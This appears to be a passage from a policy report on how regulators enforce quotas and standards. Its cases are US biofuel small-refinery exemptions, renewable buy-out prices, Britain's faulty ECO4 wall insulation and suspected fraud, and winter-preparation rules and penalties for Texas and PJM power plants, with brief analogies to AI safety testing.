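The timing of an exemption from the biofuel quota determines whether other refiners or biofuel producers lose. Suppose refiners sell 1,000 gallons of fuel, 100 of them from small refineries, and the quota is 100 gallons of biofuel. Without exemptions, every refiner owes biofuel equal to 10% of its sales. If EPA exempts the small refineries before it sets the percentage, it divides the quota by the remaining 900 gallons, so the others owe 11.1% and biofuel producers still sell 100 gallons. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes this adjustment for exemptions that EPA has already granted. If EPA exempts the small refineries afterwards, the others still owe 10%, and biofuel producers sell only 90 gallons.

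EPA can make up for a late exemption by adding the lost volume to a future quota, which it calls reallocation. It decided not to do this for exemptions from 2016 to 2022, according to Fuels Market News' *EPA announces action on small refinery exemptions*. In March 2026 it added 70% of the volume lost to exemptions it had granted or expected to grant for 2023 to 2025 to the next two years' quotas.

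That calculation relied on a forecast of 990 million exempted credits for 2025, but the actual number was nearly 80% higher. According to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026), EPA had said that it would not return to the question once it had decided the petitions. But EPA (2026) then promised to reallocate the whole difference between the forecast and the actual figure, about 770 million credits. Since the March rule replaced only 70% of the forecast, roughly 300 million exempted credits would still not be replaced.

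BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026) describes two versions of the plan EPA published in October. One would divide the extra volume between 2026 and 2027, and the other would put all of it into 2027. The comment period ended on 4 December 2026. If EPA chooses the first version, a refiner that bought all its credits during 2026 will learn near or after the end of the year that it needs more.

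Hardly anyone outside the exempt refineries likes the result. Biofuel producers want EPA to replace every exempted gallon. According to Agri-Pulse's *EPA proposes options for reallocating exempted biofuel volumes*, the American Petroleum Institute opposes widespread exemptions, because they "pick winners and losers among refiners", and also opposes reallocation. These positions are consistent because its complaint is mostly about competition. An exemption gives one refinery an advantage, and reallocation adds to it by making competitors cover the exempted gallons.

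#### The effect on credit prices

Some of the petitions that EPA decided in August 2026 dated from July 2024. Until it decided them, no one knew how many credits refiners would need. The decisions came one day before refiners had to show that they had met their 2025 quotas, and EPA postponed the deadline by a month so that the market could adjust.

Ethanol credits traded as high as $2.50 in early July. On one Monday in late August they fell by 34 cents to $1.75, as traders began to expect exemptions of about 1.8 billion credits instead of 1.3 billion, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA delays biofuel compliance deadline for oil refiners*. A week later EPA announced the exemptions and its plan to reallocate more of them. BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners* reports that the price rose from $1.78 on the Thursday before to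 $2.07 that Monday. These changes are consistent with exemptions reducing demand for credits and reallocation restoring it. But other news also affects prices, and EPA announced a later deadline at about the same time, so the exemptions may not account for all of the change. A refiner that needed 100 million credits and guessed EPA's intentions correctly could have saved $29 million by buying on the Thursday instead of the Monday, regardless of how much biofuel it blended.

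### Choosing a price, a recipient and an exit

The four arrangements let firms out of their duties on very different terms.

| Arrangement | Cost of each missing unit | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, main category (2026) | $40, fixed by regulation | A state clean energy agency |
| Britain's Renewables Obligation (2026–27) | £69.34, linked to inflation | Suppliers that handed in certificates |
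| Cellulosic waiver credit | Formula based on the price of petrol | US Treasury |
| Small-refinery exemption | Nothing | Nobody |

Setting a price in law makes a scheme more predictable, but governments can still change the price later. Ofgem's *Renewables Obligation*, a page of current rates, shows that the British price now follows the consumer price index, which usually rises more slowly than the index it replaced. The change took effect in April 2026, long after investors had built the wind farms that depend on the scheme. The UK government had also considered temporarily freezing the price. Customers gain from the change and each investor loses only a little, but future investors may ask for a higher return in case the terms change again.

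Where the money goes affects what firms and officials want. Recycling gives suppliers that comply a share of the payments for every rival's shortfall, and so a reason to complain if a rival escapes payment. It also left honest participants in the schemes poorer when other suppliers defaulted. In Massachusetts, the agency keeps the payments in a separate account. If it spends them on clean energy, the public gets something in place of the missing certificates, though not necessarily the same amount of electricity. Money that goes to a national treasury serves the quota's purpose only if the government decides to spend it that way.

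Legislators must also decide whether a firm that pays instead of meeting its quota has complied. Under the Massachusetts rule in Justia's *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, a supplier "may discharge its obligations" with a payment, so paying is a way to comply rather than a penalty. British suppliers discharged 152 obligations in 2024–25, 54 of them by payment alone. A government that published only the number of compliant firms could report near-perfect compliance while the country had far less renewable power than planned. Barbose avoids this problem by measuring certificates against the quota and treating compliance separately. Instead of accepting a payment, some states respond to a shortfall with a penalty, a waiver or a duty to catch up in a later year.

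Treating payment as compliance does little harm for electricity, because a megawatt-hour from one supplier can replace a missing one from another. But a thorough test of one developer's AI model does not make another developer's untested model any safer, so a payment could not sensibly replace the test of a dangerous model. Payment might suit a duty to fund general safety research, where it matters less which company does the work.

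#### When waivers help

A waiver is easiest to justify when firms cannot meet a quota. Without a waiver, refiners in 2012 would have owed 500 million gallons of a fuel that existed only in tiny quantities. EPA could have fined every refiner in the country for a failure none of them had caused, or ignored the law and led them to expect that it would do so again. Congress might well have repealed the whole fuel quota, including the parts that refiners could meet, so waiving the one unreachable target protected the others.

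A fixed buy-out price can often give firms the same relief as a waiver, without anyone having to judge their excuses. Massachusetts suppliers with unusually high costs may still suffer, but they know the buy-out price before the year begins. Small refineries have no fixed price, and the market price of a credit can double. Capping that price might remove the best argument for exempting them, at some cost to biofuel producers.

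Opponents of waivers argue that the mere possibility of one discourages investment. Suppose a fuel producer needs an average of 80 cents from each credit to justify building a plant. Credits will sell for $1.00 if the quota holds and for nothing if EPA waives it. If the producer sees a 25% chance of a waiver every year, it expects an average of 75 cents and does not build. Without the plant, the quota is harder to meet and a waiver becomes more likely.

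Price movements support part of this argument. In the eastern states that share a power market with New Jersey, certificate prices fell by about $10 in the first half of 2025. Barbose attributed some of the decline to New Jersey's decision to freeze its 2026 quota at the 2025 level. A wind farm can therefore lose income because another state's legislature relaxed its quota. Lower prices presumably discourage some construction, but they do not show how much.

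Cellulosic fuel is weaker evidence than it looks, because several early producers failed when their processes did not work well enough at commercial scale. One of them, KiOR, whose Mississippi plant EPA had counted on in its estimates, went bankrupt in 2014. A firmer quota would not have fixed its technology. Landfill gas, which relied on methods that already worked, grew to supply most of a billion-credit market even though EPA waived most of Congress's target every year. Investors could tolerate those waivers because EPA reset the quota to the amount it expected producers to make, so the fuel usually still had a buyer.

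Small-refinery exemptions are much less predictable. EPA has changed the test for granting them several times, decides petitions after the fuel is sold, and has reversed itself on who must replace the exempted volume. If petitions were due before the year began, EPA could include the exemptions in that year's percentage, and other refiners would know what they owed. Some refineries would suffer hardship they could not have predicted by the deadline. EPA could let them make up the missing credits a year later, as some states do for electricity suppliers, instead of waiving the credits.

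## British home insulation: targets met with faulty work

A renewable energy certificate represents electricity that a meter has recorded. Britain's Energy Company Obligation also gives energy suppliers a numerical target, but progress towards it is an estimate of how much home improvements will cut people's bills. Badly fitted wall insulation can earn the same credit as well-fitted insulation, so a supplier can meet its target with faulty work.

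The Energy Company Obligation requires medium-sized and large energy suppliers to pay for insulation, heating and similar measures, mainly in the homes of people on low incomes. Suppliers recover the cost from customers' bills. The current version, ECO4, began in April 2022, and the smaller Great British Insulation Scheme followed a year later. *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports that the two schemes had upgraded 304,500 homes by March 2025, at a cost of £4.2 billion. Suppliers must achieve total savings of £280 million a year, divided among them by size. An assessor calculates each home's energy rating, and the price an installer can charge the supplier depends on the predicted saving, which nobody has to check against the household's later bills.

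### Who could see a bad installation

External wall insulation is a layer of boards, covered with render, on the outside of a house. If the installer does not extend the edge of the roof to cover the boards, rain can get behind them. The damp may take years to show indoors, and few householders would know what to look for. At least seven other parties had a part in the work.

| Party | Role | Why it might miss or ignore a fault |
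|---|---|---|
| Installer | Does the work and photographs it | Saves money by cutting corners |
| Retrofit coordinator | Oversees the project and registers it | Often hired by the installer; had no duty to visit the site until 2025 |
| Certification body | Certifies installers and inspects a sample | Saw only a few percent of walls |
| TrustMark, a non-profit company | Runs the quality scheme and audits a sample | Too few trained auditors |
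| UKAS, the national accreditation body | Checks the certification bodies | Saw their records, not the walls |
| Energy supplier | Pays for the work | Only had to check that the installer was registered |
| Ofgem, the energy regulator | Decides whether suppliers met their targets | Had to rely on TrustMark for quality |

The energy department designed the scheme but had little direct involvement with any of them. The National Audit Office could not find anyone who could fully explain how the system was meant to work.

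Certification bodies had to inspect between 3% and 7% of each installer's external wall insulation jobs, depending on the installer's record. Installers could keep the rate low by moving between certification bodies or using several at once, so that no single body saw a long history of faults. Certification bodies also had fewer installations on record than TrustMark did, possibly because installers had under-reported their work.

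An installer caught with a faulty wall usually only had to repair it. TrustMark puts the cost of repairing external insulation at £5,000 to £18,000 if no serious damage has occurred. With a 5% chance of inspection, the expected penalty for a faulty wall is between £250 and £900. An installer that can save £1,000 per wall by working badly will therefore make more money by doing so on every wall and repairing the few that inspectors choose. The expected penalty is even lower if inspectors miss some faults. When certification bodies later inspected 4,703 external walls, they found major faults in only about half, far fewer than other auditors did, perhaps because they looked at individual measures rather than the whole house.

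TrustMark took over quality monitoring from Ofgem in 2021. It earned £45 for each installation registered, so its income arrived only after it needed to hire staff and build systems. Annual installations under ECO4 more than tripled in two years, but TrustMark's data analysis tools were not all working until the second half of 2024. In November 2022, the department had listed the risk that TrustMark would not check properly and judged it "very unlikely". In October 2024, TrustMark warned the department that a high proportion of external wall insulation was failing its audits.

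### The 2025 audits

TrustMark had deliberately inspected riskier projects, so its figures could not show how common the faults were. Ofgem therefore commissioned audits of a random sample of homes insulated before 16 January 2025. Its auditors tried to contact 3,798 households and reached 1,186. Of these, 428 refused an inspection, and the auditors inspected the other 758.

The auditors found major faults in 98% of homes with external insulation and 29% of those with internal insulation. Most of these faults affected how well the insulation worked, often by letting in water or causing condensation. 6% of the external cases and 2% of the internal ones involved an immediate danger, such as too little ventilation for a gas boiler. The National Audit Office estimates that 22,000 to 23,000 homes have major faults in their external insulation and 9,000 to 13,000 in their internal insulation.

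The refusals could have biased the results if people with damp walls were more willing to let an inspector in. But if refusals were equally common for both kinds of insulation, and every home that refused was free of major faults, the rate of major faults among the households reached would still be about 63% for external insulation and 19% for internal. Even a bias this extreme would not make the external work look acceptable.

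Two government grant schemes used the same TrustMark system with much better results. Comparable audits of the Social Housing Decarbonisation Fund and the Home Upgrade Grant found major faults in 12% of external and 10% of internal wall insulation. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2026), the government's reply to a parliamentary committee, attributes the difference to extra checks by the councils and housing associations that received the grants, and to separate audits by the accountants PwC. Housing associations also own the houses and have to deal with any damp, an interest that energy suppliers did not have in the walls they paid for. The houses and installers may have differed too, so the extra checks may not explain the whole gap.

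### Suspected fraud

Some installers may have knowingly claimed for false savings. In November 2024 Ofgem estimated, from TrustMark's data, that businesses had falsified claims for between 5,600 and 16,500 homes, worth £56 million to £165 million. This is 1.3% to 3.9% of what the schemes had cost by March 2025. The estimate excludes separate suspicions about ineligible households, and nobody knows how many of the suspect claims involved faulty work.

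The department told Ofgem to keep processing claims until it had a "very clear evidence base" for fraud above 2% of installations. But Ofgem investigated only when somebody reported a suspicion, and none of the organisations it relied on had a specific duty to look for fraud, so nobody was responsible for collecting that evidence. The Public Accounts Committee's *Abject failure of govt insulation scheme leaves households financially exposed, PAC warns* says Ofgem had identified fraud in 1.75% of installations, just under the threshold. The committee suspected that the true level was much higher.

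In April 2026 the Serious Fraud Office announced an investigation into three companies suspected of defrauding energy suppliers of at least £44 million by claiming for homes where they had done little or no work (*SFO launch appeal into suspected home heating & insulation fraud*). Police and investigators arrested four people, according to The Construction Index's *SFO arrests four over £44m insulation fraud*. Building's *JJ Crump said all work carried out under failed ECO 4 scheme* (2026) reports that JJ Crump, one of the companies, completely rejects the allegations.

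### Suspensions, repairs and reforms

The strongest measure available was to suspend installers from government work. Certification bodies had suspended 38 installers by the end of January 2025 and had reinstated 21 of them by September, after those companies repaired the faults found in a first round of audits. Those audits covered only 1,109 external walls and took place before anyone knew that nearly all such work was faulty. An installer could therefore return to government work while most of its faulty walls remained unrepaired.

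Installers are liable for repairs and are supposed to finish them within 12 weeks. By August 2025, 225 of the 388 registered wall insulation companies had overdue repairs, on more than 1,500 projects. TrustMark warned that some directors might close their companies to escape the cost and then start new ones. By mid-September, installers had fully repaired 2,934 homes, less than a tenth of the estimated total.

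TrustMark now offers an inspection to every household that had external insulation installed under the two schemes, and plans to finish the inspections by May 2027. By June 2026 it had contacted over 9,000 properties and completed more than 3,000 audits, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, *Energy Company Obligation* (McCluskey, 2026). Households with internal insulation get a letter asking them to call Ofgem if they have concerns. *PAC report on energy efficiency installations* (Brearley, 2026), a letter from the energy department's most senior official, acknowledges that having to act is a barrier for some households. This approach also depends on households noticing faults that professional inspectors missed.

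According to HM Treasury, coordinators must now visit the site for all high-risk work, installers can no longer spread their work across several certification bodies, and Ofgem can refuse to count new installations that breach the quality standards. The last change gives suppliers a reason to care about quality, because a rejected installation leaves them short of their target. However, the government refused to require an independent check of every new wall insulation project. It accepted that inspectors in future schemes should be independent of installers, and aims to reform the wider system by summer 2028. It had already decided to end the levy on bills from April 2026, and Brearley reported in June that new wall insulation under the two schemes had "virtually ceased". Most of the reforms will therefore apply to other schemes.

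### Fines for missing the number

Ofgem had been much tougher on suppliers that missed earlier targets. The Community Energy Saving Programme required suppliers and power generators to cut carbon emissions by insulating homes in poor areas by the end of 2012. Like ECO4, it credited companies with estimated savings. Six companies fell short, and Ofgem could calculate by how much. WBS Ltd, an insulation business, reports that British Gas delivered 62.4% of its obligation on time. MoneySavingExpert (2014) reports that InterGen, a generator, managed 6.4%.

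The six companies paid about £55 million in total, some of it for missing a related target, the Carbon Emissions Reduction Target. The amounts in the table come from Energy Voice and, for British Gas, from London South East (2014). lovemoney's *More energy firms fined for missing efficiency targets* gives the dates when three of the companies caught up.

| Company | What it did after the deadline | Payment |
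|---|---|---|
| Drax | Made no attempt to catch up | £28 million |
| British Gas | Caught up by August 2013 | £11.1 million |
| InterGen | Reached 61.2% by the end of May 2013 | £11 million |
| ScottishPower | Caught up by the end of April 2013 | £2.4 million |
| SSE | Caught up by May 2013 | £1.75 million |
| GDF Suez/IPM | Caught up by March 2013 | £450,000 |

The companies that quickly made up their shortfalls paid the least, though their obligations also differed in size. Drax's senior managers had known 18 months before the deadline that the company might miss its target. Ofgem set British Gas's payment so that the company would not profit from being late. This is close to the approach in deterrence theory, since Ofgem was almost certain to detect a shortfall and the penalty therefore only had to exceed the gain. Most of the money went to charities. Ofgem's *Notice of decision to impose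 a financial penalty* (2015) shows that Drax's payment funded energy efficiency work in vulnerable people's homes, due by October 2016. The homes that Drax should have insulated by 2012 might therefore have waited almost four years, or received nothing.

A penalty can be ineffective even when the target is easy to count. Six energy suppliers installed almost 1.03 million fewer smart meters than their 2022 targets required and paid a combined £10.8 million, according to Industrial News' *Six GB suppliers fined £10.8m for missing smart meter installation targets*. That is about £10.50 for each missing meter, probably less than it costs to send someone to install one.

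Under ECO4's original rules, a supplier that needed to insulate 1,000 walls could meet its target with 1,000 leaking ones, provided that registered companies had installed the insulation, but it risked a penalty if it paid for only 900 sound ones. Managers in charge of compliance would naturally concentrate on the number of walls, as Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts.

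### Estimated and actual savings in Michigan

Even with good workmanship, the count would have been unreliable if the estimates were wrong. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested such estimates on the Weatherization Assistance Program, which improves the homes of low-income Americans for free. The average household in the study received about $5,150 worth of work, such as a new furnace, insulation or draught-proofing. The program pays only for measures whose predicted benefits exceed their costs.

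The economists could not randomly decide who got the improvements, so they randomised encouragement to apply. They assigned a quarter of about 30,000 eligible households in Michigan to a group that received help with applications. Their contractors made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, but only about 6% of this group took part, compared with less than 1% of the others.

The effect of the improvements on a participating home is then

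(difference in average energy use between the groups) ÷ (difference in participation).

For instance, if the encouraged group used 0.75% less energy overall and an extra 5% of its households took part, those extra homes must have saved about 15% on average. This calculation assumes that encouragement affected energy use only by getting people into the program. It avoids comparing participants with everyone else, which could mislead because people who apply may already use energy differently.

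The improvements cut energy use by 10% to 20%, only about 30% of the predicted saving, and cost about twice as much as the energy they saved. A survey found no significant rise in indoor temperatures, so people did not appear to be using the improvements to keep their homes warmer, which would have been a real benefit. An earlier version, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), put predicted savings at about 2.5 times actual savings, while the final paper put them at more than three times. Green Building Advisor's *Is Weatherization Cost-Effective* reports that weatherization experts complained that headlines declaring the program a failure had gone too far. The result comes from one state and from households that needed a lot of persuading, so it can't be used to correct predicted savings for British homes.

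It does show that a regulator can reward energy savings for years without learning that most of them never occurred. Fowlie and colleagues cite a survey in which regulators in 81% of states with significant efficiency programs relied on engineering estimates made in advance. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Beyond the Rebound Effect*, the engineers who developed the estimating tools faced no penalty when the promised savings did not appear. If a regulator fines companies for missing a target measured by such estimates, the companies have no reason to correct an optimistic estimate, because it makes the target easier to meet.

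### Meters, delayed payment and guarantees

Paying for metered savings would have corrected the estimates and exposed some of the bad work. But a home's energy use changes for many reasons, such as a new baby or a lost job. If these changes typically move annual use by 20% either way, and good insulation saves 15%, one home provides very little evidence about an installer. Across 400 homes, the typical error in the average falls to 20% ÷ √400, or 1%, and a careless installer should stand out from a careful one. Small installers would never have enough homes for a fair test. The regulator would also have to wait at least a year and compare the results with those of similar homes without insulation, to allow for weather and prices.

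Paying installers according to metered gas savings would also change which homes they chose. A family that could barely afford heating might keep its home warmer instead of using less gas, so installers would earn less from the people the scheme was meant to help. A meter also can't detect dangerous work, such as blocking a ventilation gap, which can save gas but cause mould. AI safety work has no equivalent of even this imperfect measure.

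Delayed payment deals better with installers that disappear. If a supplier holds back £3,000 of a £15,000 job for two winters, that money is available for repairs even if the installer goes bankrupt. An installer borrowing that amount at 10% a year would pay about £600 in interest, and would presumably add it to the price. Small, careful companies with little cash might leave the market. Ireland pays retrofit grants after the work is done, and The Journal's *Retrofit grants should support those who can't afford upfront costs, says report* describes how households without savings struggle to use them. The British scheme could have avoided that problem by making the installer wait for the money instead of the household. But someone would still have to inspect the wall before the supplier released the money. If only 5% of homes were inspected, an installer would expect to lose £150 of the £3,000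 by doing bad work.

Installers already had to arrange a 25-year guarantee with an approved provider, which would pay for repairs if the installer had ceased trading. TrustMark said the guarantees should cover up to £20,000, but TrustMark, Ofgem and the department all lacked full details of them. The Independent's *Thousands of homeowners left in limbo over botched energy scheme* describes a woman in East Sussex who faces a bill of more than £40,000 with her contractor in administration. In the worst case TrustMark had seen, repairs cost over £250,000.

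In theory, a guarantor that expects to pay for bad work will inspect it and charge careless installers more. If repairs cost £10,000 a home and a quarter of installers go out of business, a guarantor needs about £2,500 for each faulty home to cover its claims, so it has reason to find out which walls are faulty. This works only if the guarantor expects to pay and can afford to. The Public Accounts Committee doubted that guarantee providers could withstand the possible scale of claims. A provider made insolvent by claims is as judgment-proof as the installers it covers. Requiring larger reserves would make the guarantees more reliable, but customers would pay for the reserves through their bills.

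Inspecting every wall looks cheap compared with repairing the faulty ones. At TrustMark's prices, repairing all the estimated faulty homes would cost roughly £120 million to £480 million, excluding damage to the houses. Spread over the 60,000 or so homes with wall insulation, that is £2,000 to £8,000 each. An independent inspection during the work would therefore have saved money at any price below £2,000 a home, provided that it prevented the faults.

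## Winter preparation of power plants and gas wells

A power plant with badly insulated pipes can run normally for ten years before a severe freeze stops it. Until then, its owner saves money, and its output looks the same as a careful competitor's. Texas now inspects plants before winter and fines owners who have not prepared. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, charges plants that fail to deliver electricity in an emergency.

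### Two freezes in Texas

A freeze in February 2011 shut down power plants in Texas and led to blackouts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, investigated together with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Their staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against cold, but owners were free to ignore the advice. Ten years later, FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said the recommendations "were not acted on" (Daily Energy Insider, *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*).

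In February 2021 a storm known as Uri caused plant failures more than four times as large as those of 2011, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). For over two days, Texas was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand. At one point operators had nine minutes to rebalance the grid before many more plants would have disconnected automatically. They rebalanced it by cutting off customers, which took more than four minutes. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, cites an estimate of more than 700 deaths. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the state at $80 billion to $130 billion.

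Across Texas and its neighbours, frozen equipment caused 44% of the failures and fuel problems another 31%. Most of the fuel problems arose because gas wells and processing plants had frozen or lost power.

Before 2021, inspectors in Texas visited 75 to 80 generating units a year. They could see whether a plant was following its winter plan, but they found it hard to judge whether the plan was adequate unless something had already frozen. An auditor who checks an AI developer against its own safety framework has the same difficulty. Owners also had to declare that their preparations were complete or soon would be, and 147 of the 153 that FERC and NERC surveyed had done so. Yet 81% of the freezing failures happened above the minimum temperature the owner had given for the unit.

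### Senate Bill 3 and the $150 form

The Texas Legislature responded within four months with *S.B. No. 3* (2021). The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), must inspect power plants and give owners a reasonable time to fix what it finds. The Public Utility Commission must fine any owner that still has not complied, up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so Texas courts do not face California's problem of deciding what one violation is. Experts cited by Mekelburg in the Austin American-Statesman estimate that winterising would cost up to $1 million per generating unit, or about $400 million for the whole state. A few days of maximum fines would therefore cost an owner more than the work.

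Gas companies got gentler terms. Their regulator, the Railroad Commission, must also allow time for repairs, and then refers the case to the Attorney General. A court can impose up to $1 million per offence for the most serious class of violation and up to $5,000 for any other. Donna Howard, a state representative, proposed an amendment to make skipping winter preparation more expensive than doing it, but it failed, according to KTTZ, a public radio station. Power companies, which had run short of gas in 2021, later complained that the gas fines were a "minor inconvenience", The Texas Tribune reports.

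The gas rules also contained a circular definition. Only facilities that the commission designated as "critical" had to winterise, but the law allowed it to designate only facilities that were "prepared to operate during a weather emergency". The second condition was presumably meant to avoid wasting scarce power on frozen wells, because critical facilities have priority for electricity during a blackout. Under the commission's draft rule of September 2021, however, a company could avoid designation, and therefore the duty to winterise, by filing a form asserting that it was not prepared and paying $150. According to public comments that the Sierra Club collected, the company did not have to say why it was unprepared.

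State senators of both parties had backed tougher rules after the storm, and a Republican, Charles Schwertner, objected that gas providers could "get out" for $150, according to Courthouse News. The commission replied that $150 was an application fee that the legislature had set two decades earlier for all exceptions, and that it could refuse applications (Railroad Commission of Texas' *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities*). By the commission's account, the form was a request for a waiver. But if the commission had no grounds for refusing, the fee would have been a buy-out price unrelated to how much work the company had skipped or how much gas the state would lose.

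The commission narrowed the opt-out in its final rule that November. World Oil's *Texas regulator closes gas-winterization loophole* (2021) reports that the new text no longer suggested that any operator could pay to opt out. Facilities that ranked between "supercritical" and "marginal" could still apply, but they had to submit evidence as well as the $150, according to Oil & Gas 360. The campaigner Luke Metzger objected that marginal wells could still opt out. Power plants can also ask for exceptions, but they must document their efforts, explain why they failed and submit a plan to comply later, so the waiver only postpones compliance.

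A definition can exclude companies from a duty without any waiver. In 2021 the commission said that more than 19,000 gas production facilities would have to winterise, but by July 2025 only about 6,300 gas facilities of all kinds were subject to the rule. The definition may account for more of this fall than the exemptions do, because the commission revised its criteria in late 2022 and the duty covers only critical facilities that are also on a state map of the electricity supply chain. The operators still covered produce about 96% of the gas on that map, so leaving out thousands of small wells may have excluded little gas while greatly reducing the number of inspections needed.

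### What Texan inspectors found

*2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (Kezell, 2026) reports that ERCOT had completed 4,588 inspections of power plants and transmission sites by the end of the 2025–26 winter. Inspectors set 75 deadlines for fixing faults in the winter of 2022–23. They set 12 the next winter, then 5, then none, although they carried out more than 450 inspections each winter. E&E News reported that by mid-2023 the Public Utility Commission had fined six generating companies a total of $900,000 and ordered four of them to invest $1.2 million in their operations. The average fine was $150,000, far less than winterising a large unit can cost. Owners who expect a chance to repair faults before being fined have little reason to fear even that amount, so the inspections and deadlines probably did more than the fines to get plants ready for winter.

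Inspectors found two violations in 8,732 inspections of gas facilities over two winters, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office's *An Audit Report on Critical Infrastructure Activities at the Railroad Commission* (2025). Both were at facilities with no winter protection at all. The Railroad Commission left operators to decide what protection they needed and whether it was sufficient. Its rule requires what "a reasonable operator" would do, and its detailed list of good practices is not binding. E&E News had reported that in the first winter of inspections, the commission cited 222 of more than 7,000 facilities, all but 10 for not filing a form. Some operators had promised to upgrade flares, which burn off excess gas, at sites where inspectors found no flares.

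The commission told the auditors that the low number of violations meant operators were complying. It also argued, correctly, that no single list of measures could suit every type of facility and every part of Texas. But the two violations suggest that an operator had to do little to comply. If inspectors penalise only facilities with no protection, an operator can avoid a penalty with one windbreak as easily as with a complete set of heaters and insulation. If a court had imposed the $1 million maximum for both violations, the fines would have averaged $229 per inspection.

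More thorough inspections would require more people who understand gas equipment. While the legislature was considering the law, the commission estimated that it would need 130 staff, costing about $21 million in the first year and $14 million a year after that (Legislative Budget Board). Even several times that amount would be small compared with the losses of 2021.

Later storms give some evidence about the power plants. The table uses Kezell's figures and covers only plants that can run on demand, so it excludes wind and solar.

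| Storm | ERCOT's severity score | Largest share of capacity out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 2,887 | 33.1% |
| Landon, February 2022 | 324 | 12.6% |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather, January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo, January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston, February 2025 | 467 | 7.7% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

Elliott and Fern were about equally severe, but Fern put less than half as large a share of capacity out of service. This is good evidence that Texas plants now cope better with ordinary winter storms. It is much less certain how they would cope with another Uri, because the worst storm since then had well under half of Uri's severity score. Texas was also misled by a falling trend before Uri hit in 2021, as ERCOT had seen frozen instruments put less and less generation out of service during cold spells.

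The Railroad Commission cites higher gas production during Winter Storm Elliott than during Uri as evidence that its rules work, but E&E News notes that Elliott was milder and shorter. Gas producers have mixed incentives. A producer whose well keeps flowing in a shortage can sell gas at a very high price, which is a reason to protect the well, but the industry as a whole earned record profits in 2021 because so many wells had failed.

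### PJM's charges for failure

PJM pays power plants in advance for promising to be available, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. When it declares an emergency, it compares each plant's output with what it expected the plant to deliver. Plants that fall short pay a charge, and PJM shares the money among those that delivered more than expected. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023) lists only two excuses: PJM had approved the outage for maintenance, or PJM had not scheduled the plant or had told it to produce less. A plant therefore pays the same whether it froze or ran out of gas.

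At the time of the 2022 storm, the size of the charge depended on C, the yearly cost of a megawatt of new generating capacity after subtracting what it would earn from selling electricity. The charge for each missing megawatt-hour was

C ÷ 30,

because PJM assumed that a year might contain 30 hours of emergency. A plant that failed in all of them would lose the whole of C. A yearly cap limited the total to 1.5 × C per megawatt, which a plant would reach after 45 hours of complete failure.

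If C is $90,000, the charge is $3,000 per megawatt-hour and the cap is $135,000 per megawatt. But PJM sets the price it pays for availability by auction, and that price can be far below C. A plant that received $20,000 per megawatt for the year would lose all of it in seven hours of failure. The cap protects plants from ruin, but it also removes the incentive to restart once a plant has reached it. In a three-day emergency like the one in Texas, a plant that had failed from the beginning would owe nothing more for the last 27 hours.

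#### The storm of December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM on 23 December 2022. At the worst point, 24% of PJM's generating capacity was unexpectedly out of service, and gas plants accounted for about 70% of that (Utility Dive). PJM did not have to cut off customers, although grid operators in the Southeast did. The threat of charges had therefore not made the plants reliable, even though the charges were certain, easy to calculate and far larger than any fine in Texas.

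PJM charged about 750 plants and other suppliers a total of $1.8 billion, or 83% of what they were due to be paid that year for being available. Their owners filed 15 complaints with FERC. Some owners argued that PJM had forecast demand badly or had not followed its own procedure before declaring an emergency. Others said PJM had penalised plants it had never asked to run. PJM asked FERC to arrange settlement talks, arguing that years of disputes could cause defaults and bankruptcies. Two owners of gas plants, Heritage Power and Lincoln Power, filed for bankruptcy in the months after the storm, though the charges may not have been the only cause.

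The settlement, which FERC approved in December 2023, cut the charges by 31.7%, to about $1.25 billion. According to PJM's *Performance Assessment Interval Settlement Implementation* (2024), firms in bankruptcy did not get the reduction, and any firm that failed to pay would owe the original amount. PJM spread 71% of the charges over nine monthly bills (PJM, 2024). Constellation and Vistra, which were owed large bonuses because their plants had performed well, had opposed the talks. The charges fund the bonuses, so the settlement reduced bonuses to companies that had kept their plants running by the same amount that it cut the charges.

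Like Becker's juries, PJM was reluctant to enforce a very harsh penalty in full, even though it had set the charges in advance. It needed the penalised plants for the next winter, so it could not let the charges bankrupt many of them. An owner deciding today how much to spend on insulation may reasonably expect another discount after the next bad storm. A discount as large as the last one would reduce the owner's incentive to insulate by about a third.

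FERC also accepted a narrower definition of an emergency in July 2023. PJM now imposes charges only when its main reserves run short and it has started certain emergency procedures. This protects plants from paying for a false alarm but makes charges rarer. Since October 2025, the plants have also had to meet new NERC standards for cold-weather preparation (PJM), so PJM no longer relies on charges alone.

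#### The storm of January 2026

PJM's plants did better in Fern than in Elliott. Romero Luna (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern*, an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that fuel problems put about 1,600 megawatts out of service at the peak, down from 9,500 in Elliott. Equipment failures fell from 28,000 megawatts to 18,000. Romero Luna attributes the improvement in fuel supply to PJM, which now tells plants to start days before a storm so that they can arrange their gas. Although customers had already paid the plants to be available, PJM paid the plants another $805 million over ten days to cover costs they did not recover from the market. Much of this went to plants PJM had scheduled early.

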